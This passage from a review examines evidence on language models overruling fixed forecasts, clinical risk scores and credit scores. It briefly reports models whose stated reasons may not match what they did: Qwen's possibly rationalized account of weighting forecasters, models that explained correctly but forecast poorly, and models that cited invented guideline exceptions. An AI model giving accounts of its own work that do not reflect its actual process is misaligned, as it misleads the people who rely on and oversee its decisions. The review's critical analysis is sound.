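- **Wrong direction.** The model moved the forecast away from the true price. This was more likely when the outside variables were only slightly unusual and similar past cases pointed in different directions.
- **Needless adjustment.** The frozen forecast was already close, and the model moved it away. Similar past cases had needed a correction, and nothing available at the time showed that this one would not.
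- **Missed reversal.** The forecast needed raising in some hours and lowering in others, but the model moved it mostly one way.

A rule against adjusting on weak signals might prevent some of the wrong-direction errors, much as it would have prevented many of the planners' small changes. The other two failures are harder to avoid because the available information contained no clear warning. The researchers do not report how often each failure happened.

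### The same variables without a language model

JudgeCast's main results compare a system that uses outside variables with a frozen forecast that doesn't. Some other methods in that comparison also use them, but the most direct test is to give the same variables to Chronos-2, which can accept them. Kwon and colleagues report that test separately. In the next table, the frozen forecast's squared error is set to 100.

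| Dataset | JudgeCast | Chronos-2 with the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic electricity prices | 78 | 63 |
| German electricity prices | 71 | 33 |
| UK COVID-19 figures | 93 | 112 |
| Online grocery orders | 93 | 114 |
| Walmart sales | 97 | 105 |
| Nordic prices, one variable shifted 12 hours | 86 | 100 |
| German prices, one variable shifted 12 hours | 83 | 87 |

In the Nordic and German markets, most of the benefit came from the variables themselves, and the statistical model used them better than the language model did. In Germany, JudgeCast improved less than half as much as Chronos-2 did with the same information.

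JudgeCast did better on the next three datasets, but the researchers chose them because the variables had not helped Chronos-2. It also performed better when the researchers shifted one variable by 12 hours, partly because GPT-5 mini labeled that variable 0 more often. This is an advantage when data are unreliable, although a company that discovers a fixed time shift can correct it.

The study has no direct results for Chronos-2 on the other five main datasets, so it's unclear which approach performs better more often. It also didn't test a regression that predicts the frozen forecast's errors from the same variables. Such a regression could learn from the same past errors as JudgeCast's memory, with much less compute.

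### Combining economists' forecasts

*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (Ren and Wang, 2025), a study of economic forecasts, has a similar gap. It uses the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which covers growth, inflation and unemployment. A simple average of the forecasts is hard to beat, even with methods that give more weight to better forecasters. Ren and Wang asked the language model Qwen to combine the forecasts instead. In the prompt, they gave Qwen three quarters of past forecasts and outcomes and told it to favor accurate forecasters, correct for slow reactions and follow recent trends.

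Qwen's percentage error was about 11% lower than the simple average's for forecasts one year ahead. The improvement was larger for growth, smaller for unemployment and close to zero for inflation. The overall difference was not significant for forecasts two years ahead. Removing any one of the three instructions made the one-year improvement statistically insignificant.

Qwen received past outcomes and each forecaster's record, which the simple average does not use. Ren and Wang's results do not include a method fitted to the same data, so the gain could come from the extra information rather than from Qwen's reasoning.

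Qwen may also have memorized the answers. The forecasts go back to 1999, the prompt gave the date, and Qwen's training text probably included the growth and unemployment figures it was supposed to predict. When the researchers asked how it had produced one forecast, Qwen wrote that it had given less weight to two inaccurate experts. But Qwen had returned only a final number, with no weights to check, so this explanation could be a rationalization.

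### Information in text

Language models have a clearer advantage when the missing information is in text, which most statistical models can't read. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, used 71 forecasting tasks in which the text was essential. In one, the text explained that past values of zero were due to maintenance and should not affect the forecast.

The statistical model Chronos had an error score of 0.492, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.509 without the text and 0.114 with it, so it was no better than Chronos at extending a series of numbers, and its advantage came from the text. When Claude corrected the Chronos forecast, it scored 0.110, hardly better than Claude alone. GPT-5.2 gained more from a starting forecast, improving from 0.271 to 0.167. The researchers designed the tasks to require the text, so these results show that models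 can use such information, but they don't measure how often a company's notes contain it.

Ashok and colleagues also asked the models to explain, before forecasting, how the text should affect the forecast. The best models gave a correct explanation and reduced the error by at least half in 75% of tasks. In many other cases, models of all sizes explained the effect correctly but failed to improve the forecast that much. A manager who read only the explanation would not notice this failure.

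Adding text can make a forecasting model more accurate even if the model doesn't use the text's content. *Semantics or Structure?* (2026) tested three forecasting systems by shuffling their texts, so that passages no longer matched the data, or by replacing them with text from another field or with nothing. Average error changed by no more than 0.5%, even when the replacement text contained the future values. The systems were still more accurate with the text component than without it, so the gain must have come from something other than the content.

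*Fidel-TS* (2025) found the opposite for a system trained on text that closely matched each period of the data. Removing the text or swapping in text from other dates raised the error on every dataset. The kind of text may explain the difference. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that text helps most when it describes things that can't be inferred from past numbers, such as future events. A company can test its own system by swapping in another product's notes and seeing whether accuracy falls.

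## Results in clinical decision support

Studies in which a language model can overrule or filter a working clinical score are rare, although hospitals seem well suited to such a layered system. They rely on many fixed scores, and their staff write long notes containing information that those scores don't use. In most clinical research, the model instead replaces the score, extracts its inputs, or explains its result. Those studies show how well models handle medical records, but not whether decisions improve when a model departs from a score.

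Hospital rules raise far more alerts than staff can use. Clinicians dismiss 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, according to research cited in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026). Even so, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that researchers studying language models had not yet tried using a patient's own data to decide which alerts to suppress.

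### A language model over a sepsis score

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest clinical example. It describes a language model added to a sepsis alarm in two San Diego emergency departments. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The baseline, COMPOSER, is a neural network that uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. Every hour, it estimates the risk of sepsis within four hours as a score from 0 to 1, and it normally raises an alarm at 0.6.

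In the layered version, a score above 0.75 always triggers an alarm and a score below 0.5 never does. Between the two:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, reads the patient's notes and reports which signs and symptoms are present.
2. A formula uses those findings to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
3. The alarm sounds if sepsis is among the top five and the model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

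The layer can therefore override the baseline in both directions. It can silence an alarm for a patient who scores 0.7 and raise one for a patient who scores 0.55.

The researchers also tried two simpler versions. One estimated the likelihood of sepsis from the same findings without ranking it against other conditions, and the other asked Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

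| System | Septic patients caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Patients wrongly flagged per 100 septic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 250 |
| Score plus likelihood of sepsis | 72.1% | 31.9% | 154 |
| Score plus ranked conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 64 |
| Score plus Mixtral's own verdict | 34.4% | 35.1% | 64 |

For every 100 patients with sepsis, the system with the ranking wrongly flagged about 186 fewer patients and missed about one more septic patient. A later six-week test on 754 patients gave similar results. The score alone and the layered system each caught 70.8% of septic patients, but the layered system raised 75% fewer false alarms per patient-hour. The system ran silently during this test, with no alarms shown to nurses, so the researchers could not measure any effect on care.

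The size of the reduction is doubtful because Shashikumar and colleagues counted correct and false alarms by different standards. They counted a correct alarm if sepsis was anywhere in the top five for a septic patient, but a false alarm only if it ranked first for a patient without sepsis. In real use, a nurse could get an alarm for a patient without sepsis because it ranked third, and the published false-alarm rate would leave that alarm out. The version without a ranking seems to avoid this problem. It cut false alarms per patient-hour by 43% with the same sensitivity (the share of septic patients caught), which is probably a safer estimate of the benefit.

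The comparison also used COMPOSER's ordinary cutoff, not a higher one that would remove as many alarms as the layer did. A higher cutoff would probably have done worse than the layer, though. The researchers had picked the band from 0.5 to 0.75 because the share of correct alarms was low and nearly constant across it. Raising the cutoff within that band would discard similar proportions of correct and false alarms, whereas the layer kept most of the correct ones. The notes therefore seem to have supplied information that the score lacked.

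Mixtral made much worse use of those notes when it gave its own verdict. It flagged as many patients without sepsis as the ranking did, but caught fewer than half as many patients who had it. Tuning may explain part of this gap, because the researchers fitted the formula's likelihoods to earlier patients from the same hospitals but did not tune the model's verdict this way. Mixtral is also an old model. Still, in the version that worked, the language model read the notes and a second formula overruled the first, so that version is a weaker test of a model's judgment than it first appears.

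Some of the remaining false alarms may have been useful. Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. They did not report a similar review of the alarms that the layer had silenced. If many of those patients also had infections, the layer removed useful warnings.

### Filters for other alerts

Home monitoring of blood pressure or oxygen also produces many false alarms. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that dismissed 83.7% of simulated false alarms. That figure means little without the share of real emergencies dismissed, because a program that silenced every alert would score 100%.

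Most research on drug interactions has tested language models as replacements for rule-based checkers, not as reviewers of their warnings. For example, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, tested ChatGPT-5 on the prescriptions of intensive-care patients, with a commercial interaction checker as the reference. Because the checker was treated as correct wherever the two disagreed, the study measured how closely the model matched the checker and could not show whether the model was ever right to dismiss a warning. To test the model as a filter, pharmacists would need to judge the disputed warnings without knowing which system had raised them.

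Older machine-learning filters learn from how prescribers respond to alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of work on preventing drug harm, reports that such filters were feasible in single-site studies. But if tired doctors dismiss good warnings, the filter learns to dismiss them too, a weakness the allergy study also notes. A language model that reads the patient's record could avoid copying those habits, but it would need separate evidence that it is accurate.

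Any new filter also has to beat very simple ones. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, replayed intensive-care records containing 175 episodes of organ deterioration. A threshold rule caught 84.6% of the episodes but raised 45.3 alerts for each one caught, or about 6,700 in all. Simply blocking repeat alerts for 12 hours cut the total by almost 90%, to about 720, but lowered the share of episodes caught to 69.7%, a loss of about 26 episodes.

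Yang and colleagues built a language-model agent to replace the rule. The agent caught 71.4% of the episodes, matching the rule with the 12-hour block, and raised 319 alerts, fewer than half as many. It raised 95% fewer alerts than the original rule, but adding the block to the rule also removes most of those alerts.

Much of the agent's success came from the software around the model. The system kept a running record of each patient and used ordinary code to hold back repeated alerts. The same model without this software caught only 13.1% of the episodes, even though it could call calculators for the relevant organ scores. Four other models working alone caught 5.7% to 22.3%.

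### Knowing when to set a score aside

A study of European heart-risk rules comes closer to a direct test of broken-leg judgment. SCORE2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and two cholesterol readings. European guidelines tell doctors not to use it for patients with certain conditions, and to assign those patients straight to a risk category instead. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) wrote notes for 30 invented patients in Portuguese and English. SCORE2 applied to 20 of the patients. The other 10 were exceptions because they had existing artery disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease or inherited high cholesterol.

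The researchers asked 11 models whether to use the score. They did not list the exceptions in the prompt, so the models had to recall them. Most models rarely missed an exception, but the worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash, used the score for 15% of the patients who should have been exceptions.

Invented exceptions were far more common in some models than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly set the score aside for 55% of the eligible patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 32.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 for 27.5%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and GPT-5 Nano never did so. Six of the 11 models sometimes justified an invented exception by citing a condition that the guideline does not treat as an exception.

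Across both languages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the score aside in 22 of 40 eligible cases (55%). Even if it also caught all 20 real exceptions, fewer than half of the exceptions it declared were real. The study made exceptions unusually common, at one patient in three. In a clinic where they made up one patient in ten, only about one in six of the model's declared exceptions would be real. The 55% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 34% to 75%, because it rests on 20 patients. But even the low end of that interval is well above the rate for the reviewer who saw a broken leg in one ordinary case out of ten and did more harm than good.

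A model can invent an exception and still reach the right final category. The researchers measured agreement with a panel of three cardiologists using weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.61, above the 0.52 for eight practicing doctors taken together. Grok-3 made no mistakes about when to use SCORE2 but scored only 0.45 because it often put patients in the wrong category. Hospitals therefore need separate checks of a model's decision to set the score aside and of its final category.

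The exceptions in this study are also easier to recognize than a true broken-leg case, because they appear in a published guideline. The low rate of missed exceptions is therefore weak evidence that models would spot an unlisted one. The invented exceptions are more worrying, since a model that adds to a fixed list will probably also make unnecessary exceptions when there is no list.

### Predicting complications after a brain hemorrhage

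Some studies compare a language model with doctors without giving the model a score to overrule. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, studied 216 patients at a Turkish hospital who had bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Such patients may lose blood supply to part of the brain days later. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive-care specialists estimated this risk from the first day's data, then again with data from day 3 and from day 5.

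The outcome was clear for 201 patients, 60 of whom had the complication. The model's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.75, depending on the day, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the specialists. The model was therefore about as good as the specialists but not better.

GPT-5.5 gave its own estimate from the whole record, which included the severity grades doctors use. The researchers did not ask it to review a score. The fact that it matched the specialists therefore doesn't show whether it would add information to an established score.

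GPT-5.5 gave false reassurance less often than the specialists (3.3% versus 11.7%). Ay and colleagues attribute this to a more cautious threshold, not to a better ranking of patients. In the same way, showing a model similar patients lowered its death predictions without improving its judgment. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's high-confidence predictions were wrong, so a rule that let it overrule a score whenever its confidence was high would allow many bad overrides.

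Another problem with the later predictions is that some day-5 records may describe patients who already had the complication, which can start on day 3. The model's AUC rose as more data arrived, but it rose less when the researchers accounted for the time of onset.

### Keeping the decision in code

Developers can avoid the question of overrides by having the model read the record and leaving the decision to a program. One reason to do this comes from the SCORE2 study, in which all 11 models extracted the six inputs almost perfectly but then made mistakes with them. GPT-4o assigned a category that contradicted its own risk figure in 10 of 40 cases. When the researchers put the extracted inputs into a spreadsheet, agreement with the cardiologists rose from 0.15–0.61, depending on the model, to 0.85–0.90. They did this only for the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applied, so the spreadsheet corrected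 errors in arithmetic and thresholds but didn't have to identify patients the score doesn't cover.

Treatment guidelines involve more branching. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared small language models with a rule program on lung cancer cases. The guidelines distinguish nine scenarios, such as treatment after successful surgery or a first treatment for cancer that has spread and carries a targetable mutation. The models and the program chose a scenario from the same structured facts and cancer stage. The researchers gave the models more help in each successive version.

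| Who chose the scenario | Exact agreement | Agreement on broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Also given the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Also told to reason step by step | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Also given nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Rule program | 79.9% | 94.2% |

The program's lead depends on the reference standard. Lu and colleagues used another program to infer which scenario the treating doctor had in mind from keywords in the doctor's plan. No independent doctors judged the cases. The 79.9% therefore measures agreement with what the doctor appears to have done, not the share of patients who got the right treatment. If the doctor made a justified exception, or the keyword search misread the plan, the rules would be marked wrong.

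With step-by-step reasoning, the model matched the program on the broader group and did worse only on the finer distinctions. The gap was widest for cancer that had spread, where the best version of the model reached 52.1% and the program 86.8%. The models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

The program applies its rules consistently, but it also depends heavily on accurate inputs. In a separate test of the whole system, the rules matched the doctor's apparent choice in 67.0% of cases when they used structured facts and a computed stage. The same rules matched in 24.7% of cases when they used a free-text summary and the model's estimate of the stage.

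Real hospital records support the same division of labor, though with a complication. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) calculated scores for stroke risk, bleeding risk and the risk of heart surgery from the reports of 255 patients at a German heart center. They averaged results over six models and compared them with a reference that cardiologists agreed on.

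| Method | Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model calculates everything | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model extracts with retrieved literature, code calculates | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Model extracts with expert instructions, code calculates | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating doctors' recorded scores | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Moving the calculation into code removed the largest errors, most of which came from the surgical score, a regression formula that the models couldn't calculate reliably. But agreement barely improved until experts had also written instructions for extracting each item. For example, they told the model to infer diabetes from a blood-sugar test even if the letter didn't mention the diagnosis. Both of the middle rows separate extraction from calculation, so most of the gain in agreement seems to have come from the instructions, although Roeschl and colleagues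 present the result as a success for the separation.

The treating doctors' low agreement with the reference also needs careful interpretation. The cardiologists who set the reference followed a standard form and assumed normal values for missing laboratory results. The treating doctors recorded their scores during routine work, and may have known things about the patient that the reports left out or interpreted some items differently.

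Bateni and Abdolali tested the same small Llama model in two roles on children with suspected appendicitis. When the model made the diagnosis itself, it missed 21 of 86 cases at the hospital where the researchers had trained their classifier and 57 of 230 at a second hospital. When the model instead extracted the inputs for the classifier, the classifier missed 2 and 15. The classifier also raised fewer false alarms than the model at the first hospital (28 against 47). At the second it raised more (43 against 31, among 71 children without appendicitis), so part of its higher sensitivity there came from a more cautious cutoff.

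Two features of the appendicitis study favor the classifier. The researchers generated the notes from tables, which made every needed value easier to find than in a doctor's own writing. The inputs also include the length of the hospital stay, which a doctor would not yet know when diagnosing a child. The language models were also given the length of stay, but only the classifier had training cases to learn how it related to the diagnosis.

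The accuracy argument for leaving the decision to code is weaker when the language model is strong. Vera Zúñiga built a system that used a model only to extract facts for six emergency calculators, and also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that read the note, asked questions, could run the calculator and gave the answer itself. The agent chose the right category in 99.6% of cases, compared with 99.4% for the system that left the decision to code. On messy notes, the agent scored 99.8% and the other system 98.6%, though the other system used a smaller model for extraction.

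When the simulated clinician sometimes couldn't answer a question or answered it wrongly, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for the code. In 2.7% of cases the agent gave an answer before the known facts had settled the category, which the code never did. The advantages Vera Zúñiga claims for code are that it behaves the same way each time, that an auditor can check it, and that a 9-billion-parameter model running on a laptop is good enough to do the reading. Zúñiga doesn't argue that code is more accurate than a capable agent.

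Real records also have more gaps than the synthetic ones. Among 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating every missing finding as normal gave the right category in 69% of the reports, and in 22% for HEART. A language model that overrules a score computed this way may only be compensating for a missing troponin result, in which case the hospital would do better to order the test.

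### Explaining a machine-learning risk estimate

When a machine-learning model estimates a patient's risk of dying at 38%, a doctor may want to know why. SHAP, a standard method for explaining predictions, divides the estimate among the inputs, so that age might add six points and a normal oxygen level subtract two. Language models can turn these figures into sentences. Unlike in the earlier tests of stated reasons, where the language model explained its own verdict, here it explains the machine-learning model's estimate, so a faithful explanation has to identify the inputs that shaped that estimate.

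In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model the patient's data and the predicted risk of death, without the SHAP values. They compared the factors in its explanation with the three that SHAP ranked highest, dividing the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors across both lists. Two lists of three factors with one in common would score 1 in 5, or 0.20. The average score was 0.171, and half of the explanations shared no factor with the SHAP list.

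The researchers also split the task into four steps, including one that consulted clinical guidelines. The overlap fell to 0.077, while the explanations cited guideline criteria much more often and scored slightly higher for plausibility (0.70 against 0.67). The comparison covers only 14 patients, so these differences could easily change in a larger study. The low overlap in both versions is unsurprising because the language model could not see how the predictor had used the data. It gave the reasons a textbook would give for a similar patient, so its output was a second opinion on the patient, even though it read as an explanation of the prediction.

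An obvious remedy is to put the SHAP values in the prompt. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 120 intensive-care patients, with and without the predicted risk and SHAP values in the prompt. Another language model graded the reports from 0 to 100 on qualities such as precision and usefulness. Adding both raised the average grade by 1.4, 5.3 or 1.2 points, depending on the prompt. The choice of prompt made a far larger difference. Without the added information, the average was 68.4 for the simplest prompt and 88.6 for a five-turn conversation.

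These grades measure the quality of the report, not whether it attributes the risk to the right factors. A hospital can check the attribution with ordinary code that compares the factors in the text with the SHAP values, much as a bank can check an explanation against the points on a scorecard.

*Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to explain a model's predictions of death within a year of a heart-failure diagnosis, including how certain the predictions were and the possible consequences of a mistake. Three clinicians, one of whom had helped develop the method, reviewed the output favorably but wanted better technical accuracy on speculative tasks.

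The evaluations by Zhu, Yeh, Yu and their colleagues all concern the generated text, and none establishes that clinicians' decisions changed. A clear explanation might persuade a doctor to follow a good estimate she would otherwise have ignored, or to trust a bad one. A hospital could test this by showing every doctor the risk estimate and a random half of them the explanation as well, then comparing how often each group followed estimates that proved right and estimates that proved wrong.

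## Results in credit scoring

Loan officers overruled credit scores long before language models existed, and bank examiners check how the resulting loans perform. Most evidence on whether such overrides help comes from people adjusting a lending model's output. Language models have mostly predicted default from the same data a formula already had, which makes it harder for them to add anything.

### How banks count overrides

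The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners, defines a separate rate for each kind of override. The high-side rate is the number of declined applicants at or above the cutoff divided by all applicants at or above it. The low-side rate is the number of approved applicants below the cutoff divided by all applicants below it.

In the lending example, the score declined 200 of 1,000 applicants and the language model approved 60 of them, for a low-side override rate of 30%. The model also declined 40 of the 800 applicants the score approved, for a high-side rate of 5%. The override rate across all applicants was 10%. Because the same decisions produce three different rates, a limit on overrides means little unless the bank specifies which rate it applies to.

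Bankers have long heard that the limit on overrides is 10%. In an undated answer to a reader, the trade site BankersOnline confirmed the rumor that examiners treated a rate above 10% as a reason to look for discrimination, but added that the figure was not in the examination procedures and could change at any time. Under the procedures in the OCC's handbook, examiners check whether the bank has set appropriate limits on exceptions to its lending policy, whether it stays within them, and whether they are reasonable, but the bank chooses the number. In the lending example, a 10% limit on each side would, by luck, have flagged the model's approvals, which lost money, and passed its declines, which saved money.

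The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point about exceptions in general. Many exceptions may mean the bank is taking too much risk, or that its policy is too strict and turns away good business. No exceptions may mean the policy is too loose or too vague for anyone to break.

Banks tell these cases apart by recording how the exceptions perform. Examiners look for reports that show how loans with exceptions perform as a group and by type, including loans with more than one exception, and whether some types default more often. The reviewer picks a reason code, such as "long-standing customer" or "recent pay rise", from a fixed list, and the bank compares default rates between codes. The comparison needs a lot of loans. If the 60 approvals in the example were spread evenly over six codes, each code would have ten loans, and a difference between two defaults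 under one code and four under another could easily be due to chance.

A language model can pick a reason code as easily as a loan officer can, but the comparison then depends on whether the code names what affected the verdict. To avoid relying on the model's own explanation, the bank can add a second field that records which part of the file changed the verdict when removed. The bank also needs to store the score, the cutoff, the prompt and the model version to rerun the case later.

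These performance records cover only low-side overrides, because a declined loan has no outcome. The Basel Committee's international capital rules require banks that set their capital using their own rating models to identify overrides and track their performance separately, but this tracking has the same gap.

Banks could fill the gap with a standard procedure that the OCC's handbook calls a champion and challenger strategy. The bank keeps its current rules, the champion, for most accounts and applies an alternative, the challenger, to smaller test groups at the same time. If the challenger is the score plus a language model and the bank assigns applicants at random, this becomes the randomized comparison that needs no outcomes for declined loans. The handbook also mentions capping such tests, for example at 5% of new loans, which limits the damage from a bad layer but means a clear result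 takes longer.

### Guidance that covers the score but not the layer

On April 17, 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theory. A scorecard fitted to thousands of past loans would normally count as a model, even though using it takes only addition, but a scorecard whose points were chosen by a committee through discussion might not.

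The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. In a layered system, it therefore covers the scorecard but not the language model, which has the most discretion and can overrule the scorecard.

A footnote still directs banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. One of its principles is also easy to apply to a language model. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, the guidance recommends evaluating that judgment by comparing the model's output with real outcomes.

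The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, withdrew several older texts, including the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. That guidance had listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners were finding (OCC, 1997). The bulletin also said the agencies planned to ask banks about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

The OCC's *Credit Risk* (2026), a June bulletin, withdrew other texts but left the retail lending handbook in place. The new lending handbook quotes the retail handbook's passage on automated approvals at length. That passage calls for a clear audit trail showing how each approval was made, and for controls on manual reviews that can catch unfair lending. Examiners who apply it to a language model's overrides would ask for much the same records as they ask for from human underwriters.

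### Adding a second score without a reviewer

Before a bank lets anyone overrule its score, it can try combining the score with another one. An example in the OCC's credit card handbook divides 2,500 borrowers equally among 25 cells, based on five bands of the bank's own score and five bands of a credit bureau's score, and gives the share of each cell that later fell behind on payments.

If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 200 on its own scale, it accepts 1,500 borrowers, of whom 5.7% fall behind. The handbook reports that using both scores can lower that rate to 5.1% without reducing the number of borrowers.

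| | Borrowers | Fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Own score of 200 or more | 1,500 | 86 |
| Removed: own score 200–219 with bureau score below 650, or 220–239 with bureau score below 600 | 300 | 31 |
| Added: own score 180–199 with bureau score of 700 or more, or below 180 with bureau score of 750 or more | 300 | 21 |
| After the exchange | 1,500 | 76 |

Since the number of approvals stays the same, the improvement can't come from a stricter cutoff. The bureau score must contain information that the bank's own score lacks.

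A language model's estimate of default risk could replace the bureau score in this table. The bank would then fix in advance which combinations to approve, and would see how each performed. Nobody would have to judge whether a well-written reason justified an exception. The weak point is the 300 added borrowers, whom the bank's own score would have declined. The handbook assumes that their payment records are known, but a real bank would have to lend to some of them to find out.

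### What lenders' judgment has added

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment that added human judgment to a lending model. The participants were 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit and subscribed to Credit2B. Credit2B's neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line. In December 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended line to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation.

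The slider led companies to increase their departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% more than companies without it did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted credit from the safest-looking customers toward ones with lower scores, but they didn't lend more overall.

Over the next two months, late payment, weighted by how much credit each customer had, fell by 13% more among customers of companies with the slider than in the other group. The chance of a debt going to a collection agency also fell by more. Extra caution can't explain this, because total lending hadn't fallen relative to the other group. The lenders seem to have had information that the score didn't include.

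Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The researchers fixed each company's mix of customers in December and measured how payment changed afterward. The companies with the slider had moved credit toward customers with low scores, many of whom may have just had a bad month and been about to recover. "Default" included bills only one to 30 days late, and two months is too short to show whether the gain lasted. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

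Results for different kinds of customer show where the judgment helped.

| Customers | Did the slider increase departures from the recommended line? | Late payment, compared with companies without the slider |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies with no social media accounts | Yes | Improved more |
| Private companies with social media accounts | Not clearly | No clear difference |
| Public companies | Not clearly | No clear difference |
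| Customers with more lenders than the median | Yes | Did worse |

Costello and colleagues conclude that lending models now draw on sources such as social media, leaving human judgment useful only for the most obscure borrowers. The two middle rows support this only weakly, because lenders there made little extra use of the slider and their judgment had little chance to help or harm. These lenders may have known when they had nothing to add, which would be a valuable skill in a reviewer.

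The last row shows a problem with judging overrides by defaults alone. Lenders with the slider took more risk on customers that other lenders were also courting, and those customers paid less reliably. But the lenders with the slider also saw a larger rise in future orders. A sales-minded lender may have accepted late payment in exchange for new business. A language model told only to predict default can't make that trade, while a model that reads sales correspondence might make it without being asked.

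Lenders also disagreed about the same customer. The spread of their adjustments was more than three times the average adjustment. The researchers take this as a sign of private information, since every lender should have adjusted the same way for a public fact that the score had missed. But random error would produce the same spread, so only the payment results can distinguish the two explanations.

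Older studies cited by Costello and colleagues have mixed results. Degryse and colleagues found in 2013 that loan officers' discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could. Puri and colleagues found in 2011 that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from others, which would suggest that discretion helped if those borrowers had looked riskier on paper. In Chinese small-business lending, Chen and colleagues found that human discretion helped more when there was more soft information, meaning impressions and facts that don't fit a standard form.

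In an experiment with auto loans by Jansen and colleagues, loans underwritten by an algorithm were 10.2% more profitable than loans underwritten by people and had 6.8% fewer defaults. This result is compatible with that of Costello and colleagues, because Jansen and colleagues compared an algorithm with people, while Costello and colleagues tested whether people improve on an algorithm whose recommendation they can already see. Similarly, the emergency physicians were less accurate than a simple score but still knew something the score didn't include.

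### Information in notes and loan descriptions

Private information helps a language model only if someone has written it down. Some of Credit2B's subscribers record comments about their customers. Costello and colleagues found that lenders were more likely to have commented on a customer in the year before a large adjustment to that customer's credit line than in the year before a small one.

This suggests that the notes contain some of the information that influenced the lenders. It doesn't show that the notes predict payment, and the researchers had too few comments from the companies in the experiment to analyze them further. The notes can also be hard to interpret. In one, a customer wrote, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys", and then thanked the lender for its generous terms. Costello and colleagues treat such messages as valuable information. A lender who knows the customer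 can tell whether this is a sincere promise or a polite warning, but a language model given only the sentence may not be able to.

Researchers have built a risk indicator from the descriptions that borrowers write on peer-to-peer lending sites, where individuals fund each other's loans. This text differs from a loan officer's notes because the applicant wrote it to get the loan. If a language model gives better scores to well-written descriptions, applicants can have another language model write theirs, and the descriptions may no longer reveal what they once did.

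A bank can use the exchange described above to check whether its own notes help. It asks the model for one default estimate with the notes and one without, then checks which improves the table at the same number of approvals. If the estimates do equally well, the model is getting nothing useful from the notes.

### A language model shown a random forest's prediction

In August 2026, Datta and Prahallad studied what happens when a language model sees a classifier's output. They used records of 30,000 credit card customers, 22.1% of whom defaulted. Each record had 23 items, such as credit limit, age, past bills and past payments. They trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on 24,000 of the customers. Claude Sonnet 5, with extended thinking turned off, then predicted default for 2,000 others. Each prompt included 12 labeled examples, half of them defaulters.

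| Who predicted | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.790 |
| Language model, all 23 items | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.719 |
| Language model, the forest's eight most important items | 0.543 | 0.529 | 0.723 |
| The same, plus the forest's prediction | 0.491 | 0.524 | 0.782 |
| The same, plus predictions from three classifiers | 0.446 | 0.510 | 0.776 |

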